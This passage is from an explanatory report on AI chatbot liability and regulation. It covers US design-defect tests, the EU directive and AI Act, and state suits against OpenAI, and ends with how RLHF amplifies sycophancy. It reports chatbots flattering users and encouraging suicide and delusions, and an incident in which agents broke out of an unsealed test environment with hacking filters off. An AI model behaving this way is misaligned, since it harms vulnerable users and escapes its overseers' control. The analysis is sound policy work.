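Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. For example, a jury doesn't need an engineer to explain that a kitchen chair is defective if it collapses under someone eating breakfast. A claimant would argue that nobody expects a homework helper to encourage suicide, but it's much less clear what an ordinary person expects of a companion chatbot in the fifth month of a romantic role-play. California courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, so OpenAI can argue that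 a language model is too complicated for it. Florida is more favourable to claimants, because its supreme court decided in 2015 that they can rely on the test without pointing to a safer design.

The risk-utility test compares the product with a safer version the company could have sold instead. The product is defective if the injuries the safer version would have prevented outweigh its added expense and lost usefulness. Many states require the claimant to present this safer version, known as a reasonable alternative design. In California, once a claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

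Here is an example with invented numbers. A chatbot has 10 million users and causes 4 serious injuries a year per million users, or 40 in all. Its developer could add a safeguard that recognises a suicidal crisis building up over a long conversation, stops any role-play and offers a human counsellor. The safeguard would reduce the rate to 1.6 per million, or 16 injuries a year, preventing 24.

| Effect of the safeguard (invented figures) | Value per year |
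|---|---|
| Benefit: 24 injuries prevented, at $5 million each | $120 million |
| Cost: engineers and counsellors | $30 million |
| Cost: 2 million harmless conversations interrupted by mistake, at $5 each | $10 million |
| Cost: 2 new injuries, to people whom the interruption puts off seeking help, at $5 million each | $10 million |

Write *N* for the number of users, *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the injury rates without and with the safeguard, *L* for the loss from one injury and *B* for the total cost of the change. The design without the safeguard is defective if

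*N* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *B*.

In this case the left side is $120 million and the right side is $50 million, so the chatbot is defective.

But suppose the chatbot caused only 12 of the 40 injuries, and the other 28 people would have been harmed anyway. A safeguard that still prevents 60 per cent of the injuries the chatbot causes would now prevent about 7 a year, worth $36 million. That is less than $50 million, so the design passes. The result changes because the chatbot caused fewer of the injuries, even though the safeguard is just as effective.

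The test doesn't require the safest possible product either. Under the original figures, if live human review of every worrying conversation cost another $100 million a year and prevented 8 more injuries, or $40 million in harm, the company could leave the review out.

Jurors listen to experts on both sides, read internal emails and form a judgement; they rarely do calculations like these. Only the developer can estimate at all accurately how often injuries occur with and without the safeguard.

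Alignment research matters here because a claimant needs evidence that a safer design was feasible. If researchers publish a training method that halves sycophancy and leaves a model just as useful, a developer that ignored the method will struggle to argue that it had no alternative. If nobody knows how to train a fault away, the claimant can propose a cruder fix, such as shorter sessions. The Raines, for example, asked the court to order age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. California juries in strict-liability cases may also hear about safety measures a company took after the injury, and OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued.

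### Was there an adequate warning?

A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Garcia says she would have kept Sewell from using the app if she had known of its dangers. The founders objected that her complaint didn't show she had used parental controls or regularly read warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring a claimant to plead such a history, and let the claim proceed.

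A trial might have been harder for Garcia. Under Florida law, someone who ignored a product's warning, or who already knew of the danger, cannot claim that a missing warning caused the injury. This is a problem for anyone who clicks through terms of service. But a short notice that a chatbot can make mistakes gives a company only limited protection, because it doesn't warn parents that a child could become emotionally dependent on a character.

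In other cases "warning" means something else. The parents of the student who died of an overdose complain that ChatGPT's answer lacked a crucial sentence, so their claim is closer to the one over the mushroom encyclopedia than to one over a missing label. In the first Florida State University suit, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, as Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In 1976 California's supreme court imposed on psychotherapists a duty to protect a patient's intended victim. Extending that duty to a company with hundreds of millions of users would be a large step, though such a company can search conversations for threats in a way that no therapist can.

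### Did the defect cause the injury?

The claimant has to show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defect. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to blame one person for another's suicide. In Florida, a hospital with custody of a patient may have a duty to prevent the patient's suicide, but most people and companies have no such duty. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies did not have custody of her son, so Judge Conway relied instead on the foreseeable risk the company had created.

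Facts about the individual matter a great deal. The Habib complaint describes a healthy boy with no history of mental illness, and a police investigation found no cause in his family or emotional life. Soelberg had been through a divorce and had struggled with alcohol, according to the complaint his own estate filed. These troubles don't excuse ChatGPT's maker if the chatbot made them fatal, but the company's lawyers can offer them as another explanation.

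OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will die whatever the chatbot tells them, and others may be alive partly because of it. So the fact that someone confided in ChatGPT and later died is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the death. The transcripts are much better evidence, and claimants in most suits over psychological harm have nothing comparable.

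The claimant also has to show that the particular defect caused the injury, which can be difficult even when the product as a whole seems to be responsible. Garcia complained that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages. But until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, so a check that only enforced the rating would have let a 14-year-old in. She would have needed to argue for a check that sent teenagers to a more restricted version.

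The causal chain is longer when someone other than the user is hurt. The first complaint over the Florida State University shooting, quoted in EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026), claims that the gunman's conversations would have led "any thinking human" to expect an attack, and that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to. CampusIDNews' *OpenAI facing lawsuits following Florida State dining hall shooting* reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could have found online and did not encourage illegal activity. If that is right, the jury has to ask whether the gunman would have done the same with a search engine.

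In the Soelberg case, federal judge Richard Seeborg had to separate two such chains. OpenAI asked him to throw out the son's suit because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. He refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, partly because a chatbot might have encouraged delusions in a way that caused a man's suicide but not his mother's death, or the reverse. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

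Product liability may not cover some injuries. Mondaq cites a December 2025 decision about online gambling, in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. In New York, a claim by a person who became psychotic but suffered no bodily harm might fail for the same reason.

### Content or design: free speech and Section 230

The social-media cases are the closest guide to how courts may treat the two legal shields, Section 230 and the First Amendment. In 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars. The companies asked the judge to set the verdict aside. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains why the judge refused on 9 June. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had hurt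 the claimant regardless of the content, and the jury had been told repeatedly not to base liability on anything Section 230 protects. On the First Amendment, the judge similarly distinguished between harm from a platform's content and harm from its design. Meta expects an appeal court to overturn the ruling.

Section 230 probably protects chatbot companies less than social media companies. It covers information that comes from someone else, such as a photograph an Instagram user uploads, whereas ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model. A company can still argue that its model only rearranges text other people wrote. In *Garcia*, the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the claim that their app was not a product.

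The free-speech question is harder for chatbots because their content and design are difficult to separate. One can describe Instagram's endless scrolling without mentioning a single post, and a chatbot's missing age check without mentioning anything it wrote. But a bad schedule for reducing epilepsy medicine is dangerous only because of what the words mean, and a judge who follows the mushroom case might well call it content. Sycophancy is in between. It appears only in words, but it is a general tendency that training produced, and it occurs whether the user is discussing a poem or a plan to die. The Florida State University suits look most exposed to the content objection in their claim that ChatGPT supplied facts about guns, and least exposed in their claim that nothing in the system combined months of warning signs.

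Conway left the speech question open. She agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, as a beer seller had once been allowed to invoke the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It had compared its characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) express anything. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Mealey's is wrong to report that the outputs "are not protected speech", because she had not decided that question.

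FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by an American free-speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force, because people who ask a chatbot about politics or religion have an interest in getting an answer, even if no human composed it, and a state that could penalise any output would have the power of censorship that Ball and Hackemann worry about. Still, treating chatbot output as protected speech would not necessarily end the suits, because the law already punishes some speech, such as fraud. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a widow suing over the Florida shooting argues that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct.

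### The European Union's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles several points that American claimants still have to argue in court. It covers products that companies first supply or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December" until a correction in May 2026.) Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, so parties may dispute whether a new model behind an existing chatbot makes it a new product.

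The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. Its preamble includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. But it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. European courts may therefore also have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice counts as part of the product or as information.

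A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but it depends on what people are entitled to expect rather than what they actually expect. The court has to consider how the product may change as it continues to learn. It also has to consider the particular needs of the product's intended users, which could matter for an app aimed at teenagers. A better version released later does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

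Consider a family who claim that a companion chatbot launched in 2027 gave their daughter severe depression. The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so they need no physical injury, though they do need a diagnosis. They begin with little more than her transcripts. If these and other facts make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests, with protection for trade secrets. The family still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions can help:

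- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Once the family have established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it.

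The company can rebut all of these with evidence. But it can't rely on a clause in its terms of service that excludes liability, and it owes the family the same amount even if a third party is partly to blame. If the daughter was at fault, the court may reduce the award.

The development-risk defence protects a maker who proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available during the relevant period. For software, that period extends beyond the launch for as long as the developer can still send out updates, because the product remains within its control. The defence would therefore give little protection to a developer that learns of a fault in March and leaves it in place until an injury in June.

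The defence covers only faults that nobody could discover, so it does not protect a developer whose chatbot has a known fault that nobody can fix. Researchers had described sycophancy in language models by 2023, so a developer could hardly plead ignorance of it in 2027, even if no training method removed it completely. In a US state that requires claimants to show a reasonable alternative design, the lack of any cure could defeat the claim, unless a cruder safeguard would have worked. Under the European approach, the seller pays for harm from a known fault that research has not yet solved, provided that people are entitled to expect a chatbot without it. So although the law cannot remove such faults, as critics object, it can determine who pays for the harm they cause.

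Member states may drop the development-risk defence and make companies liable even for undiscoverable defects. They can keep existing national rules that do this, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. On most other points they have to follow the directive exactly.

The directive does not cover many of the harms that critics of the AI industry care about most. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, and only natural persons can claim. The engineering firm Arup could not use the directive to recover the money it lost to deepfake fraudsters, nor could people claim because Clearview copied their faces. A parent in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could not have used it to recover the lost allowance, though one who became ill under the strain might have tried to claim for the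 illness. Other laws, such as data-protection law, still apply to these cases. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product.

### The British proposal

The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 remains in force and focuses on damage from tangible products. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on replacing many of the Act's rules. The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes that software and AI systems would count as products and that people could claim for psychiatric harm.

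The Commission is more explicit than the EU about platform design. According to The Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026), the Commission's definition of a product would include features such as recommendation algorithms and endless scrolling. A British claimant in a case like the one against Meta could then cite a statute for the distinction that the Californian judge drew.

The Commission has also proposed an unusual rule for cases in which proof is exceptionally difficult. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect or take on the burden of disproving it. If it accepted the defect, damages would start at 50 per cent and the court could adjust them. A chatbot maker that cannot explain why its model behaved as it did might pay less by accepting the defect.

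Like the EU, the Commission would keep the development-risk defence. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish a final report late that year. The government would then still have to decide whether to legislate.

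## What can regulators demand before and after an AI product is sold?

Liability suits begin after an injury, but regulators can act earlier. They can ban a product, require the company to test it before sale, monitor its performance afterwards and order the company to withdraw it. The European Union has the fullest set of such powers over AI. The United States has no comparable federal law, so state attorneys general have begun to make similar demands of OpenAI under consumer-protection statutes, written mainly to stop false advertising and other dishonest business practices.

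### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, takes its method from European safety rules for products such as toys and lifts. The law sets requirements in advance, the manufacturer shows that the product meets them, and public authorities keep an eye on what is on sale. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, distinguishes four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans nine practices. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the indiscriminate copying of face photographs from the internet to build a recognition database, which is what Clearview did. Lawmakers added the ninth in 2026, after the Grok images. It covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate pictures or sexual images of children.
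- High risk: companies may sell systems for uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan, but only if they meet a long list of requirements.
- Limited risk: most chatbots belong here, and their makers mainly have to tell people that they are talking to a machine.
- Minimal risk: spam filters and most other software have no new duties.

A system's risk level depends on what it is for. A general chatbot is therefore usually a limited-risk system, even if it flatters a suicidal teenager. An authority could still try to bring it under the ban on harmful manipulation.

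The duties take effect in stages. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
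| 2 December 2026 | The ban on generating non-consensual intimate images and sexual images of children |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Duties for AI inside products that already have their own safety law, such as toys |

Nobody knows yet whether the high-risk rules reduce harm. The rules also don't cover most systems already on sale when they start to apply, unless the developer later changes the design significantly.

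### A hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a company in Ghent wants to sell a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. It exempts programs that do only a narrow preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common format, but a program that builds profiles of people can't use the exemption. If the program also judged applicants' enthusiasm from their faces, the ban on emotion recognition would prevent the company from selling that feature.

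The company must then identify and reduce the risks, examine its training data for bias, and write technical documentation. The program must log its operation, and the employer's staff must be able to understand its rankings and overrule them. If the company trained the program on ten years of hiring decisions from an engineering firm that had hired mostly men, it would have to look for any effect on the rankings and correct it.

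These requirements are quite general. For example, the Act calls for "appropriate" accuracy without setting a number. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and authorities presume that a company following an official standard meets the requirements that standard covers. The standards bodies missed their deadline in 2025, which was the main official reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

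The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the rules before it is sold. An independent body must carry it out for many medical devices and some face-recognition systems, but a company selling a hiring tool does its own. The company reviews its documentation and quality controls, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the program and enters it in an EU database. This is unlikely to satisfy critics who object to companies judging the safety of their own products, although a false declaration now has legal consequences.

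The employer who buys the program also has duties, as a deployer. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the program.

After the sale, the company must keep collecting information on how the program performs. If an employer in Porto notices that the program never ranks anyone over 50 near the top, the employer must suspend its use and alert the company and the authorities. If the program's rankings breach discrimination law, the company must report this as a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The company must also correct the program, withdraw it (stop selling it) or recall it (switch it off for existing customers).

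If the company does nothing, the national authority can order any of these steps and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. It can also act against a program that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 2 billion euros could pay up to 60 million. For banned practices, the maximum is 35 million euros or 7 per cent. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures in each case.

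### Discrimination as a safety defect

An engineer can test a kettle by boiling it 10,000 times and counting how often the handle breaks, but counting isn't enough to show that a hiring program discriminates unlawfully. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through the Ghent program, which recommends 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, but whether that is unlawful depends on the reason for the difference. If the program marks applicants down for gaps in employment, it will mark down many mothers, and a European court would ask whether the job really requires an unbroken career.

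A technical standard could require a hiring program to select women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate at which it selects men, the threshold that American federal guidelines adopted in 1978 as a warning sign of discrimination. A program at 81 per cent would then pass, even if some of the women it rejected had good discrimination claims. A safety standard can tolerate a small failure rate because no product is perfect, but each applicant has her own right to fair treatment, even if the program treats most women fairly.

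Almada and Petit (2025) develop this objection in *The EU AI Act*, arguing that the law attaches fundamental rights to a legal method designed for safety hazards, and that the two fit together badly. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) were more worried that the draft left much of the real rule-making to private standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights and in which industry has far more representatives than the people affected. They also criticized the draft for giving those people no way to bring a complaint.

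The final Act meets some of these objections. Anyone can complain to the national authority, and people seriously affected by a high-risk system can demand an explanation of its role in the decision. Equality bodies can obtain a developer's documentation. Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems. The Act also leaves discrimination and data-protection law in force, so a rejected job applicant can still sue the employer, with better evidence than before.

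That last point seems to be the best reply. The conformity assessment can't establish that a hiring tool respects everyone's rights, but the documents it produces may help a court decide whether the tool violated someone's rights. The protection is still patchy, because private employers generally don't have to do the rights assessment required of public authorities.

In the Dutch childcare benefits case, these rules would have required the tax authority to examine the model's effect on families before using it, and to use a system whose scores its staff could interpret. The authority would have been unlikely to miss the model's use of nationality, but the AI Act would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule.

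### Approval before sale

Drug regulation is much stricter. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company also needs the agency's permission to begin testing the drug on people. It usually tries the drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on up to several hundred patients, then on hundreds or thousands more, often comparing it with a placebo. The FDA reviews the design and results of these trials but rarely runs them itself. Since 1962, it has required evidence that the drug works, in addition to evidence that it is safe.

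The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasises that this power to refuse approval gives companies a strong reason to provide the regulator with evidence they would otherwise not collect, or would keep to themselves. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, proposed approval stages for the most powerful general-purpose models, in which developers would have to prove their models safe.

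*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is more doubtful about approval regulation, which it defines as a licence that depends on required experiments. Carpenter is a historian of the FDA, and he and Ezell think approval regulation would fit the most advanced AI poorly if lawmakers simply copied it, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can yet describe the possible harms well enough to test for them.

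To test a drug for epilepsy, researchers give it to people with epilepsy at a stated dose and count their seizures. A chatbot is hard to test this way because it has no patient group, no dose and no single outcome to count. The same person may ask it about epilepsy medicine on Monday, a history essay on Tuesday and a divorce on Wednesday. Doctors do prescribe approved drugs for unapproved purposes, but they judge whether the drug suits the patient, and a chatbot's user usually has nobody to make that kind of judgment.

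Chatbots also change too fast for long trials before sale. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, while OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. A two-year trial of GPT-5.4 would have provided little evidence about the product most people were using by the time the trial ended.

Allowing chatbots only for listed purposes would make such trials possible. A regulator could instead test every advanced model for dangers such as help with making weapons or breaking into computers, whatever its intended use. That is more practical, but a model could pass all those tests and still encourage a user's delusion. Researchers could run a trial of chatbots among teenagers that measures distress and sleep, and a regulator could require one without first working out how to test chatbots for every use.

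### Rules for uses or rules for models

If a general-purpose model has no single use to test, perhaps regulators should regulate its uses instead. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur quoted in Willison (2024), compares the developer of a model to the developer of a web browser or a calculator, who can't guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. He warns that if developers were liable for all uses, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could afford to build general-purpose tools. He would regulate applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

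The hiring tool fits this view well. The harm arises in recruitment, the employer decides how much weight to give the ranking, and a rule about recruitment applies whichever model the tool uses. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is based on much the same idea.

A law confined to high-risk applications works less well for ChatGPT. When Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT about suicide, he was having an ordinary conversation with it, and no hospital, school or employer had put it to a special use. OpenAI was both developer and deployer. Such a law would not have covered his case. Howard's worry is most persuasive for small developers who publish models for anyone to download, since they can't see what users do afterwards.

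The EU ended up regulating both. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training material, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a scale that only well-funded companies can afford. Developers of those models must test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission doesn't have to approve these models before they go on the market, but it can examine them itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw them.

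### Florida's case against OpenAI

In December 2025 a coalition of 42 American attorneys general asked 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to Legal Newsline's *McCuskey, others want AI companies to protect children*. These are standard product-safety measures, but attorneys general can't impose them by letter. Kentucky then sued Character Technologies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

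In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including negligence, design defect and public nuisance. Several counts rest on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under the act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

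The deception claims avoid the hardest problem in the families' suits, because Florida need not prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. It has to show that OpenAI misled people. The complaint quotes the company's assurance that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in one's pocket. Florida sets these beside a study in which chatbots made errors in about 45 per cent of answers about the news. (The study covered several chatbots, so the figure isn't ChatGPT's own.)

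A company can fix a deception by changing its advertisements, though, without changing the product. The unfairness and design claims are the ones that could force OpenAI to change ChatGPT itself, but on those claims the state faces the same arguments about causation and safer designs as any other plaintiff.

The state can seek up to $10,000 for each violation that OpenAI knew or should have known was unfair or deceptive. The maximum total depends on how a court counts violations. For a false safety claim seen by a million Floridians, it could range from $10,000, if the court counted the whole advertising campaign as one violation, to $10 billion, if it counted each person who saw the claim.

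Florida's design claim goes beyond present harms, alleging that OpenAI and Altman knew of risks that, by their own account, include human extinction, and that these outweigh any benefit of ChatGPT. Extinction would make the loss *L* in the risk-utility calculation almost unlimited, but nobody can give a credible probability of it for a chatbot already on sale, and Altman's warnings have mostly concerned more powerful future systems. For a reasonable alternative design, Florida suggests among other things that OpenAI should have followed its own scientists' safety recommendations and kept its safety research teams. OpenAI has the obvious reply that a research team isn't a design. Still, a state government is treating the neglect of safety research as a reason for liability, which makes it hard to present product-safety regulation and alignment research as a choice between two responses.

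The complaint asked for penalties, damages and orders about children's data and misleading claims. It did not ask the court to restrict the development of new models. Uthmeier added that demand on 28 September, after the Hugging Face break-in, in a motion for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six orders that he wants. OpenAI would have to stop:

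- developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval"
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
- collecting data from children under 13 without first giving written notice
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, or failing to warn that it is unsafe
- claiming that ChatGPT has human attributes it lacks
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged

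The first order would be a form of approval before sale, and even before development. As WLRN reports it, the order doesn't specify who would approve a model or what test they would use, the matters that Carpenter and Ezell find difficult. Consumer-protection law is also an awkward basis for the order, since a model still in training hasn't deceived any customers. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that an injunction under the statute applies throughout Florida, but apparently no further. OpenAI could presumably comply by training its models elsewhere.

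Much of the motion's evidence comes from the AI industry. The motion quotes Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, as seeing "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that rules should cover the whole industry.

### The eight states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The eight suits allege that OpenAI hurt children and misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. California filed a suit in November. Arizona calls the chatbot "uniquely sycophantic" and alleges that OpenAI concealed this from its customers, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. The complaint thus bases a consumer-fraud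 claim on a tendency that alignment researchers study as a training fault.

The states are also suing over OpenAI's agents. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to the company about the Hugging Face incident. They complained that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking and had not made sure that the test environment was sealed. This is an ordinary safety complaint, like one about a chemical plant that tests a reaction without checking the valves. Idaho went further in its October suit and alleged "a plausible threat of civilisational collapse", as quoted in AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

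Press accounts differ about what the states want done with future models. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) paraphrases some of the demands as restricting the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* quotes Arkansas as asking the court to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented". The quoted wording does not mention self-improvement or human values.

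Under an order of the kind Xinhua describes, OpenAI would need a test of alignment that a judge could apply, and researchers don't agree on one. Arkansas's wording would require only a judgement about safeguards, which could include a properly sealed test environment. Read literally, that wording would also stop the tests that show whether a safeguard works, though Arkansas presumably has in mind experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

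Most of the other remedies are more familiar: changes to ChatGPT, clearer disclosure of risks, penalties and damages. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, including a version for teenagers that it introduced in August. AsiaOne notes that all the alleged incidents may predate that version. But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

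Suits of this kind can produce large settlements. To settle claims by nearly every state, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Those measures bound only Meta, which promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI's request for rules that cover every company is convenient for a defendant, but it is fair, because a lawsuit against one company can't impose rules on the others.

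### State statutes and federal pre-emption

Some states have passed rules that cover everyone. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has a similar law, which the state's attorney general enforces.

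Both states have also passed laws covering frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's law, also in force since January 2026, requires the largest of them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law makes a developer wait for approval. Both require companies to tell the public about their precautions, but largely let them choose what precautions to take.

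Congress could override these laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and this one asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws but not those on child safety. In October 2026 Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said that more than 150 AI bills were before Congress, that most had not even had a committee vote, and that it was "foolish" to wait (HPPR, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*, 2026).

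Companies can also challenge state laws under the Constitution. xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing that it compels speech, burdens trade between states and is too vague, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. The consumer-protection suits are less vulnerable to such challenges because they rest on statutes that apply to every business. In its suit, Florida disclaimed any federal claim and cited the federal children's privacy law only as a measure of what is unfair under Florida's own statute. When OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court.

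## How far can alignment research reduce harms from products in use?

If a court or regulator orders a company to make its chatbot safer, the company's engineers need to know how. Alignment methods have measurably reduced unintended behaviour such as sycophancy. But most of the measurements come from the companies themselves, and RLHF, one of the field's standard methods, is part of the reason chatbots flatter people.

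### How RLHF favours agreement

RLHF is one of the last stages in making a chatbot. It usually goes like this:

1. The company takes a model that has learned to continue text from a huge collection of documents, and trains it on examples of good answers.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
3. The company uses those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the most common version, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, the reward model predicts that a share 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)) of raters will prefer it. A lead of one point means about 73 per cent.
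4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the model it started as.

Raters' approval is an imperfect guide to quality because people like to hear that they are right. In a toy example with invented numbers, someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. Answer A points out the flaw and has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5. Answer B praises the plan and has a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.9. The reward is quality + *w* × approval, where *w* is the weight given to approval.

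| Weight *w* | Reward for A (honest) | Reward for B (flattering) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

A leads by 0.2 in quality and B leads by 0.4 in approval, so B wins once *w* exceeds 0.5, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how far the training then shifts the chatbot's behaviour. In an idealised version of RLHF, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* measures how strongly the training favours answers with higher rewards. Suppose the chatbot originally gave the flattering answer 10 per cent of the time. With *w* at 1, that rises to 23 per cent if *β* is 5 and to 86 per cent if *β* is 20. With *w* at 0.25 and *β* at 20, it falls to about 1.5 per cent. RLHF can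 therefore reduce or increase flattery, depending on which answer the reward favours.

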